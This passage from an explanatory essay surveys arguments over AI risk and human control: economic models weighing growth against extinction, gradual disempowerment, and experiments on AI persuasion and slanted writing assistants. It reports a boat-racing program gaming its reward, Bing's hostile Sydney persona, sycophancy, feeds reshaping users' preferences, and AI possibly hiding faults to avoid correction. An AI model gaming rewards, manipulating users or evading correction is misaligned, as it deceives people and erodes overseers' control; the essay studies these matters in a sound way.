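Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. The parameter γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a person consumes more. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility whether they start poor or rich. When γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, so no amount of consumption can raise utility above ū.

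The planner should stop when one more year of growth is no longer worth one more year of risk. Jones shows that this happens when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, a ratio of roughly 6.

If the AI brings growth of 10 percent a year and an extinction risk of 1 percent a year, then g/δ is 10, and the planner should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility this value is ū + ln c, so ln c has to rise by 4. Consumption therefore grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent a year. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so the planner accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

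Small changes overturn this result. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, already below 6, so the planner never turns the AI on. If the risk stays at 1 percent but γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1. That value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, so the planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

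#### What longer lives add

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI, and it asks how large that risk can be before the planner should refuse. It also lets AI reduce ordinary deaths. The following are the highest risks that Jones finds acceptable:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
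|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ = 2, a person's yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich she becomes. Jones discounts future years at 1 percent a year, after allowing for births, and another 1 percent of people die each year. If AI makes consumption unlimited, utility is 7 every year, which adds up to 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year, and the total is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. The planner should therefore accept a risk of at most 1 − 325/350, about 7 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, the total with AI rises to 7/0.015, or about 467, and the acceptable risk rises to about 30 percent.

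Unlimited wealth would do little for people who are already fairly comfortable, but doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 would do a great deal. Jones points out that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because both concern how long people live.

The choice of reference class can change the decision about whether to go ahead with AI. Laplace's 1 percent is below every figure in the table, so an optimist who trusts that estimate and Jones's model should go ahead. Counting only ten dangerous inventions gives 8 percent, which is too high when γ is 2 or more, unless AI also makes people live much longer.

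Jones acknowledges that the models treat losing a tenth of the population for certain as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone, though many people think extinction is worse. The models also leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, as Jones notes. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. In 2025 he reported an error in his code, and his corrected version favours a pause in some cases where the original did not.

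Growiec and Prettner ask how much a planner would pay to lower the risk, and find that the planner would pay a great deal, even with the kind of utility that makes gambling on AI look attractive. An optimist who would accept the gamble therefore still has good reason to spend heavily on improving the odds. If γ is high enough that wealth has a limited value, and no amount of safety work can remove the risk, the planner may prefer not to build the AI at all.

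Like the welfare figures, Jones's models assign no value to control, because they include only what people consume and whether they are alive. The planner in his models also chooses for everyone, although Jones notes that poor people would accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

#### The cost of waiting

Optimists can fairly complain that discussions of risk often leave out the people harmed by delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper about AI far more capable than any human, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person gains nothing by playing.

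His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent AI cured ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This limit depends on the size of the medical gain. If people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would be 33 percent.

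Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts low, launching at once is usually best. If it starts higher, the best delay is typically only a few years, because some people will die while waiting. He finds that the best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and pointless if it is very slow.

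The 97 percent figure concerns only average life expectancy. At a 96 percent risk of early death, the expected remaining life is 56 years, which is more than 40, but only because a 4 percent chance of living for many centuries raises the average. Hardly any patient would agree to an operation with those odds. Bostrom's simple model was only meant to show when life expectancy goes up, and his more detailed models allow for each extra year being worth less than the one before.

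He also counts only people who are alive now. Extinction would be a much greater loss if future generations matter too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply to critics concedes that counting only living people may not be the right moral view, but defends it as part of a larger view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

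Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that a heart patient decides for herself, whereas whoever launches a superintelligent AI decides for everyone, including those who refused. Many people would want a say even if the risk were worth taking.

### Optimists who fear AI

Nielsen worked a good deal on AI between 2011 and 2015, then began to doubt whether he should have. He still admires what technology has achieved. As a boy he expected nuclear war, acid rain or the hole in the ozone layer to kill vast numbers of people. Later he saw governments and scientists make progress on these problems in ways he had not foreseen. He concludes that pessimism often involves a kind of hubris, because people take their own failure to think of a solution as proof that none exists.

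But he calls it foolish optimism to assume that safety will take care of itself. He compares this to being diagnosed with cancer, deciding to "choose optimism" and carrying on as before. In his view, a wise optimist accepts that the danger is real and works to overcome it.

He worries most about what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. He thinks science will probably lead to one eventually and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner, though he admits this is largely an intuition. A detailed argument is hard to give because any route to disaster that people can already describe doesn't take a superhuman mind to discover. That is a reasonable excuse for the lack of proof, but it also makes his claim hard to test.

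Nielsen disagrees with those who see the reversal of control as the main danger. He thinks the amount of power AI provides matters most, whoever directs it. A perfectly obedient system could do enormous harm if a dictator or a doomsday cult used it. If he is right, the optimists could be wrong about the outcome even if the dissenters are wrong about control and AI remains a tool in every sense.

The other worried optimist is Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), a speech in Berkeley, he argued that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". When he calls himself a technology optimist, he mostly means that he expects AI to become extremely powerful, perhaps soon. Someone could believe that and still expect everyone to die, so this belief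 isn't optimism in Königs's sense. But Clark also thinks people can probably get AI to work for them, although he says success isn't certain.

Clark gives two main reasons for his fear. One is that engineers grow these systems more than they design them, and that larger ones more often behave as if they recognised what they are. He asks his audience to imagine a hammer that comes off a factory line and says it is a hammer. The image is weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing could say such a thing without any awareness. Clark accepts this, and says he worries because nobody can fully explain or predict the behaviour, whether or not the awareness is real.

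Clark's other reason comes from a 2016 experiment at OpenAI. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same high-scoring targets repeatedly while crashing into walls and catching fire, and it never finished the race. Like Wiener's war-game machine, it did what its designers had rewarded instead of what they wanted. The mistake was easy to correct because anyone watching the screen could see it, and the only damage was to a simulated boat. Clark thinks that training a language model to be helpful raises the same problem, and there the mistake may be much harder to see.

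Both men want people outside the AI companies to be able to notice such mistakes. Clark urged the public to force companies, including his own, to publish what they know about systems that misbehave and about AI's effects on jobs and mental health. Nielsen expects companies to supply the safety that customers will pay for and to neglect or resist the rest, whatever their founders intend. He decided not to work for an AI company unless it made major sacrifices for safety, and in 2024 he wasn't sure any of the leading ones did.

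## Arguments that AI acts on its users, and the replies

Clark's simulated boat did something nobody wanted, but it didn't direct anyone. People who think AI reverses control have to explain how a system that does something unwanted, or one that works very well, could direct people. Harari's explanation is that AI makes decisions. Others point to what companies reward their systems for doing, or to what happens when institutions stop needing human work. These explanations are independent, so someone can reject Harari's and still have reason to worry.

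### Whether a machine can decide

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024), an interview about his book *Nexus*, Harari points out that people decided what to print on a printing press and which cities to destroy with an atom bomb. He thinks AI will begin to make such decisions itself, and will eventually decide which new AIs to develop. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Barnes & Noble, he adds that AI can write a new commentary on the Bible, while Gutenberg's press could only copy the text.

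He argues that people have always decided what their technologies do, but that AI can make decisions and invent things on its own. He concludes that people may lose control of AI and that it may take power away from them.

Harari overstates some of his supporting claims. In the Davos talk, according to the Digital Watch transcript, he said that AI "can learn and change by itself". A chat assistant usually can't in the sense most listeners would have in mind. Its maker fixes the model's internal numbers before release and changes them only by retraining it, although the assistant may keep notes on a user and consult them later. But Harari's argument depends only on the claim that AI makes decisions, and an assistant that picks a night flight has made a choice that no person made.

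It is harder to show that AI has power than that it makes decisions. Harari mentions AIs that decide who gets a loan, a job or a university place. In each case, someone gave the system that task and could in principle take it back. The bank still controls its lending, even if the applicant has no say in the decision.

Harari's remarks about dictators help fill this gap. No democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, he says, but subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who brings in an AI more capable than himself has a subordinate he cannot control. The AI would not need formal authority. The ruler could dismiss it at any time, but he might rely on its advice when deciding whether to do so.

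In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, entirely rejects this description, responding to a television interview in which Harari made the same claim (Margaryan, 2025). An agent, she writes, acts with forethought, intention, "self-reactiveness" and "self-reflexivity". The last two are psychologists' terms for holding one's conduct to one's own standards and examining one's own thoughts. In her view, machines currently have none of these, so AI is a tool that people use for their own purposes. She argues that people who credit machines with agency are handing it to those who design and control the machines.

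Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". If Harari and Margaryan watched an assistant book a flight, they could agree that nobody told it to choose the night departure. Harari would call that choice a decision and Margaryan would say a decision takes more than that, but the booking would be the same either way.

They do disagree about one matter of fact, whether an AI system's purposes always come from people. Margaryan's account fits a gym whose assistant talks customers out of cancelling, because the gym wanted that. It fits Clark's boat less well, because the designers chose what earned points but none of them intended the boat to drive in circles.

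Margaryan also writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control". This advice would be odd if applied to a hammer, which cannot leave anyone's control. She warns that people may become dependent on AI tools and the logic these tools encode, and lose some of their autonomy. That comes close to saying that a tool can influence its user, so her view is nearer to Harari's than their slogans suggest.

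Word choice can still have practical effects. If a bank calls its lending system an agent, its managers may find it easier to blame the system for unfairly refusing a loan, whereas Margaryan's vocabulary keeps the blame on the managers.

### Rewarding a system for changing its user

A system can change its user without deciding anything in Margaryan's sense. Suppose a company adjusts its system to raise a measure such as the time people spend on it or how often they approve of its answers. Suppose also that what the system shows people affects what they want later. If changing those wants raises the measure more than satisfying them does, the adjustments will tend to produce a system that changes them, even if nobody at the company intended it.

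Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make this point more generally in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), citing computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Where incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those incentives more effectively than people did. They think recommendation algorithms have already made online content more addictive, and expect more capable systems to find human weaknesses faster.

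To illustrate the incentive, suppose a video app shows Maya one kind of video each evening, and its maker rewards it for the minutes she watches. At first she will watch cookery for 10 minutes or angry political clips for 6. But an evening of angry clips gives her a taste for them, and the next evening she will watch them for 20.

| First evening | Second evening | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|
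| Cookery | Cookery | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Angry clips | Angry clips | 6 + 20 = 26 |

If only the first evening counts, the app does best with cookery, which gets 10 minutes rather than the clips' 6. Over both evenings it does best with the clips, which get 4 fewer minutes on the first evening but 10 more on the second.

Starting with clips can bring more minutes on average even if her taste isn't certain to change. Let p be the chance that one evening of clips changes it, and assume that the app goes back to cookery if it doesn't. Starting with clips then brings an average of 6 + 20p + 10(1 − p) minutes over two evenings, which is more than the 20 from cookery alone when p is above 40 percent. Over a month, the app still loses only 4 minutes on the first evening but may gain 10 on each of the next 30, so starting with clips brings more minutes on average if p is above about 1.3 percent.

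A video app could change its users' tastes without planning ahead. Its maker might try two versions on different groups for a month and keep the one with more viewing. If one version lastingly changes people's tastes so that they watch more, the maker will tend to keep it, even if it only ever picks the next video.

It is hard to say whether the app has harmed Maya, because it is unclear which of her preferences should count. Before using it, she would have chosen cookery. Now she prefers the clips and may well give the app a good rating. Micah Carroll and co-authors have worked on the mathematics of preferences that change in this way. If only earlier preferences count, we have to condemn a music teacher whose pupil comes to love Bach, but if only later ones count, we have to excuse any manipulation that works.

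Chat assistants are less likely to change their users' tastes when their makers reward each answer separately, because that training doesn't favour answers whose benefit comes only in a later conversation. It can still produce sycophancy, in which the assistant caters to tastes that users already have. The risk of changing those tastes grows if a company starts to reward the assistant for how often people come back.

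#### Better rewards and other products

A defender of the technology can reply that the company chose to reward the app for minutes of viewing. Its engineers could instead make the app ignore everything after tonight, or reward it when people say their time was well spent. This is a fair reply, and it puts much of the responsibility on the company. But a rival that keeps the old reward can sell advertising on 26 minutes of viewing instead of 20. Asking people afterwards also has the problem shown by Maya's good rating.

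Users can also switch products, but switching helps only when they notice a fault and dislike it. By the second evening Maya prefers the clips, so a competitor offering cookery would struggle to attract her.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can influence people as much as this argument requires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They think some well-known tests of persuasion show little, because participants who agreed with the AI gave up nothing, or at most a £20 bonus that went to charity.

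That prediction dates from April 2025, and experiments on newer systems are a better guide than the reasoning behind it. Even if the prediction holds, it doesn't settle Maya's case, because she only watched what came next and nobody had to talk her into anything.

### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose their influence, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, this would happen step by step as AI replaced people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues claim that these three systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately keep them that way, for example by voting or by choosing what to buy. They think it may matter more that the systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI took over that work, institutions would have less need to serve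 people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy. Pay for work makes up about 60 percent, a share that has been stable for over a century. People can buy coffee because they have earned money and because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn it too. If AI did most of the work, the money now paid to workers would go to the AI's owners, and businesses would make what those owners wanted. A strike would no longer stop a factory, and a boycott by people with little money would hardly hurt a company.

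Wages might be a poor warning sign. In a simple model that the paper adapts from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. A few years of rising wages would therefore not show that the hypothesis is wrong, which also makes it hard to test.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed rulers to give their subjects more say in government. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also be less responsive. An automated force might also obey an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse.

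The evidence about states is mixed. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong institutions. Pensioners are also hard for the hypothesis to explain, since governments spend heavily on them even though employers don't need their labour. A supporter could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

The argument about culture is based on an idea from the study of evolution. Songs, customs and ideologies survive only if people pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so an ideology could survive even if it ruined its human followers.

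The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. But the harm was small, and people spread much of the material out of fascination, so Sydney is weak evidence that a culture could do without people.

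#### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think that using one system to correct another could weaken people's influence elsewhere. If a government taxed rich companies to support people who had lost their jobs, it could protect incomes but reduce people's influence over the state. Citizens who once paid for the government would now depend on it for money, which would give it leverage over them. Companies that AI had made rich could also spend more on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and favourable laws would make them richer still.

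Competition drives the process, even if nobody wants the outcome and no AI seeks power. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and may go out of business. States face similar pressure from rival states. People also have less reason to spend years training as translators if they expect machines to do the work, so human skills may decline before the machines are ready.

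In the milder version of the outcome, people grow richer while deciding less and less. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues use the harsher version to argue that lost influence could lead to a risk of extinction. Their argument depends on further assumptions, above all that governments would fail to protect even people's food and homes.

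### Slow adoption and human supervision

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both versions. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, both of which they consider important. Researchers may invent new methods quickly, but companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work before the products have much effect. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. Electricity didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their buildings and their workers' jobs. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

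Adoption can be slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly using doctors' own diagnoses.

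Slowness alone doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a loss of influence that takes sixty years is still a loss. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, similarly argues that AI may differ from past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. But slow change does give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

A better answer is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will stay in charge. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, including audits, limits on what a program can access, alarms that call a person when something unusual happens, and circuit breakers like those regulators introduced after automated trading seemed to contribute to a crash in share prices in 2010. They don't expect a person to approve each action, because they say someone with that job either starts to approve everything automatically or loses out to a less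 safe system. They predict that more and more human work will consist of instructing and supervising AI systems, much as factory workers now look after machines.

The dispute depends on whether supervising AI will continue to need people. If it does, people will keep their wages and bargaining power, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe will stall. If AI becomes better than people at supervising AI, it will take over that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although states may find it hardest to hold back there.

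News about individual models will not settle this. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that some readers had moved towards their position after the disappointing release of GPT-5 in 2025. They thought one product should not change anyone's view of such a long process. The same applies to more impressive releases since then.

### Whether people would resist

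In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, leave out what people would do about it. He points out that all the feedback in these scenarios makes matters worse. In them, companies gain influence, which makes them richer and more influential, while the public looks on. In his view, people react to what they believe a technology is doing to them. They form movements, go on strike and demand new laws, which can slow or reverse the process. The results would also differ between Europe, China and the United States, which have very different institutions.

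Jedlička sees early signs of such resistance in American screenwriters' 2023 demands for limits on AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did and may act before the technology is ready. He calls an upheaval caused by people's expectations of advanced AI a "social singularity". A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

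How much control people keep depends heavily on whether they resist, as an invented example shows. People in an institution make all the decisions at first, but each year the institution hands AI a tenth of the decisions they still make. After 20 years people make about 12 percent of the decisions, and their share keeps falling towards zero. If people also win back a twentieth of AI's decisions each year, their share settles at one third, where losses and gains balance because a tenth of one third equals a twentieth of two thirds.

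But people may find it harder to win anything back once they have lost influence, since a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. If the rate at which people recover decisions shrinks in proportion to the share they still make, their share still falls to zero, only more slowly. Jedlička is right that leaving out resistance can change the forecast, but the resistance probably has to come early.

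Jedlička cites the Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but they expect a state with AI surveillance to be able to stop it in advance. Jedlička grants that unrest could fail, or even strengthen those in power, and he doesn't rule out disempowerment. He mainly gives reason to expect a more turbulent transition and to be less certain of its outcome.

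### Competition as safeguard and as cause

Ridley has a more optimistic reason for doubt, which is that he expects "a whole ecosystem of different species of AI". In a London talk described in the Rational Optimist Society's *Ridley* (2026), he told his audience that the right pronoun for AI is "them", not "it". He compared AIs to viruses and great white sharks, which can kill us but don't take over the world because each has to compete with so many other species. McBride summarizes Ridley's thesis as "Use an AI to catch an AI" in *New Podcast*, which announces an interview with him.

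Competition between AI companies is a good argument against the fear that a single AI will seize control of everything. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each has a motive to expose a rival's system that misbehaves. But this balance could fail if one system got far enough ahead. That has happened at least once in nature, when our own species outcompeted its rivals across the whole planet. Harari also sees single giants coming to monopolise one area of the economy after another, partly because algorithms make centralisation more efficient.

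Competition among AIs keeps any one of them from taking control, but it does little to protect humans from AIs as a group. The argument is therefore less effective against gradual disempowerment, which never depended on a single AI. Harari also describes many AIs, potentially billions of agents in banks, universities and armies.

Ridley therefore sees competition as the safeguard, while Kulveit and colleagues see it as the cause of the loss of human control. For example, ten haulage firms might each have a dispatcher who approves every route. If one firm lets its AI choose the routes alone and cuts its costs by 5 percent, the others have to follow or lose their customers. No firm or AI dominates, as Ridley would predict, but all ten dispatchers have lost control over the routes. The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* described the same trap.

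The customers have gained from cheaper deliveries, and an optimist will say that this is the point of competition. As long as customers choose the winners, firms and their AIs have to please them. The disagreement becomes serious if most people have too little money for their choices to matter. Ridley has reason to worry about that too, since his theory of progress relies on people being able to refuse a bad deal.

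Governments can also change what firms compete over. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies once competed by neglecting safety, and that such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs. A law requiring a dispatcher at every haulage firm would remove the 5 percent advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopted them could fall behind others that didn't, and no world government exists to bind them all.

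### Looms, television and AI

Optimists can object that people have said all this before. Weavers feared that the power loom would put them out of work, and critics of television complained that it shaped what viewers thought and wanted, but neither machine took control of anyone. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews upheavals including the printing press, nuclear weapons and the internet, and finds that societies eventually managed to govern them all. He expects much the same of most uses of AI, although he thinks a few extreme ones might escape control.

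The old complaints had some basis, as the weavers' losses and Nazi radio showed, but people chose to buy the looms and decided what to broadcast. A television station sends everyone the same programme and cannot tell whether a particular viewer has changed her mind. An AI assistant talks to each user separately and gets her reaction within seconds. Social media feeds already do some of this, so AI's influence on users looks like a large difference in degree from earlier media.

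AI would differ in kind from earlier tools like the loom if it could choose steps that kept people from correcting it, for example by hiding its faults. Only experiments and records of real incidents can show whether AI systems do anything like this.

AI would also differ in kind from earlier tools if it left people no other work to move to. The power loom took over weaving and little else, so a weaver's daughter could become a clerk, and her employer would need her enough to listen if she went on strike. Kulveit and colleagues describe an AI that could do the clerk's job too, and whatever job came after it. This is a forecast, and it can't be tested against any earlier machine.

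Makrehchi proposes signs that would suggest a real break with the past. One is that AI systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another is that AI overwhelms schools, laws and labour markets within months, when they would need years to adapt. But slow disempowerment could continue for years without producing this second sign, because these institutions might be able to adapt to each year's change. Detecting it would require tracking how much people still decide. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of large companies' major decisions that AI systems make.

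## Experiments on how AI changes people's beliefs, choices and skills

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to interact with an AI system or not. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the AI caused the difference. Such experiments are a good way to find out whether AI changes what people believe, choose or can do, but they are less useful for showing whether it does so for purposes of its own, because the researchers usually set the system's goal in advance.

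### AI against champion debaters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would have no real edge over trained people in persuading someone to act against their own interests. Six months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues began four experiments that bear on this prediction, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In 18,978 conversations, AI systems or people tried to change the minds of 6,923 participants. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, committing to their main analyses before collecting data.

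The first three experiments were about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a partner who argued for the position, and rated it again afterwards. The partner was either a person or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is how much further participants' ratings moved than the comparison group's.

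The researchers tried hard to find people who might win. They started with ordinary members of an online panel, then held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and kept the best. They also recruited debaters, including four world champions, who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. Finally, the researchers recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

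| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved participants by about 13 points on average. The researchers also estimated an effect for each panel member and debater, and none exceeded the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a position at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

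The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts in them, but their effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. (The comparable lead before coaching was 6.0, which is higher than the 4.6 in the table because the table also draws on the canvassers' experiment, where the AI did less well.)

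A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

The likely reason is that a faster writer can fit in more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more. Whether the claims were true mattered little, and participants whose partner had made more false claims were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up. That should worry an optimist like Deutsch, who relies on people to spot bad ideas.

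Having to type also puts human debaters at a disadvantage against AI. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in the time she took to type 54. People might therefore close some of the gap in persuasiveness by talking, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text.

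#### Persuading people to give money away

The fourth experiment used real money because people lose nothing by changing an answer on a questionnaire. Each of the 2,888 participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to a canvasser from the fundraising firm, which had collected more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Others first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to explain what donations achieve. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

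This only partly counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The donors gave up a pound at most, and many people are glad to have helped a charity, so it would be odd to say that they acted against their own interests. Testing the prediction as worded would mean trying to talk people into something that really harmed them, which few ethics committees would allow. The broader belief that training and experience let people keep up with AI no longer looks right, at least for text conversations with strangers.

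#### Who chose the aim

In every one of these conversations, the researchers told the AI what to argue for and which strategy to use, and the AI chose the facts and wording. The experiments therefore show that one person can use AI to influence another, and can do so more effectively than by hiring a world champion debater. They are not evidence that AI moves people towards goals of its own.

AI persuasion could give some people more influence over others. Hackenburg and colleagues think influence could pass to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. They also think cheap persuasion could help small charities and local campaigners compete with richer rivals.

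An optimist can point out that AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A version of GPT-4 then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered two months later. Many people had assumed that argument could hardly change such beliefs. Unlike a leaflet or a television programme, the AI could reply to each person's own reasons, which probably helped.

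This is good evidence that AI's influence can leave people better informed. But in a 2026 preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, Costello and co-authors have since found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. In the conspiracy trial, as in the donation trial, the AI moved people in the direction the researchers had set.

### Writing assistants with a slant

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence them less openly than an opponent in a debate. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock online discussion with at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One of three groups wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for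 three quarters of a second. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word with the tab key or ignore it.

The researchers had secretly instructed one assistant to argue that social media is good and the other to argue that it is bad. When a writer argued strongly for the opposite view, the model's output began to shift toward hers, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence to return it to the assigned view.

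In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people who wrote with an AI assistant slanted toward one opinion were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that opinion as people who wrote alone. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The experiments covered subjects people care more about, including the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants did not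 notice the slant. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 and reports that it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text.

Warning people before or after they wrote did not help. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that slanted suggestions also shifted people's views more than ready-made arguments for the same side did. The researchers' explanation is that people tend to adopt views they write out themselves.

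*Reactive Writers* (2026) adds another explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Suppose a teacher has two thoughts in favour of standardised tests and two against, and the assistant suggests only the two in favour. She agrees with both and accepts them, so her text ends up more favourable than she was before she started writing. The research was not designed to prove cause and effect, but this explanation fits the finding that warnings don't work, because a warning that the assistant is biased doesn't remind the teacher of the two thoughts she has missed.

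#### When nobody chose the slant

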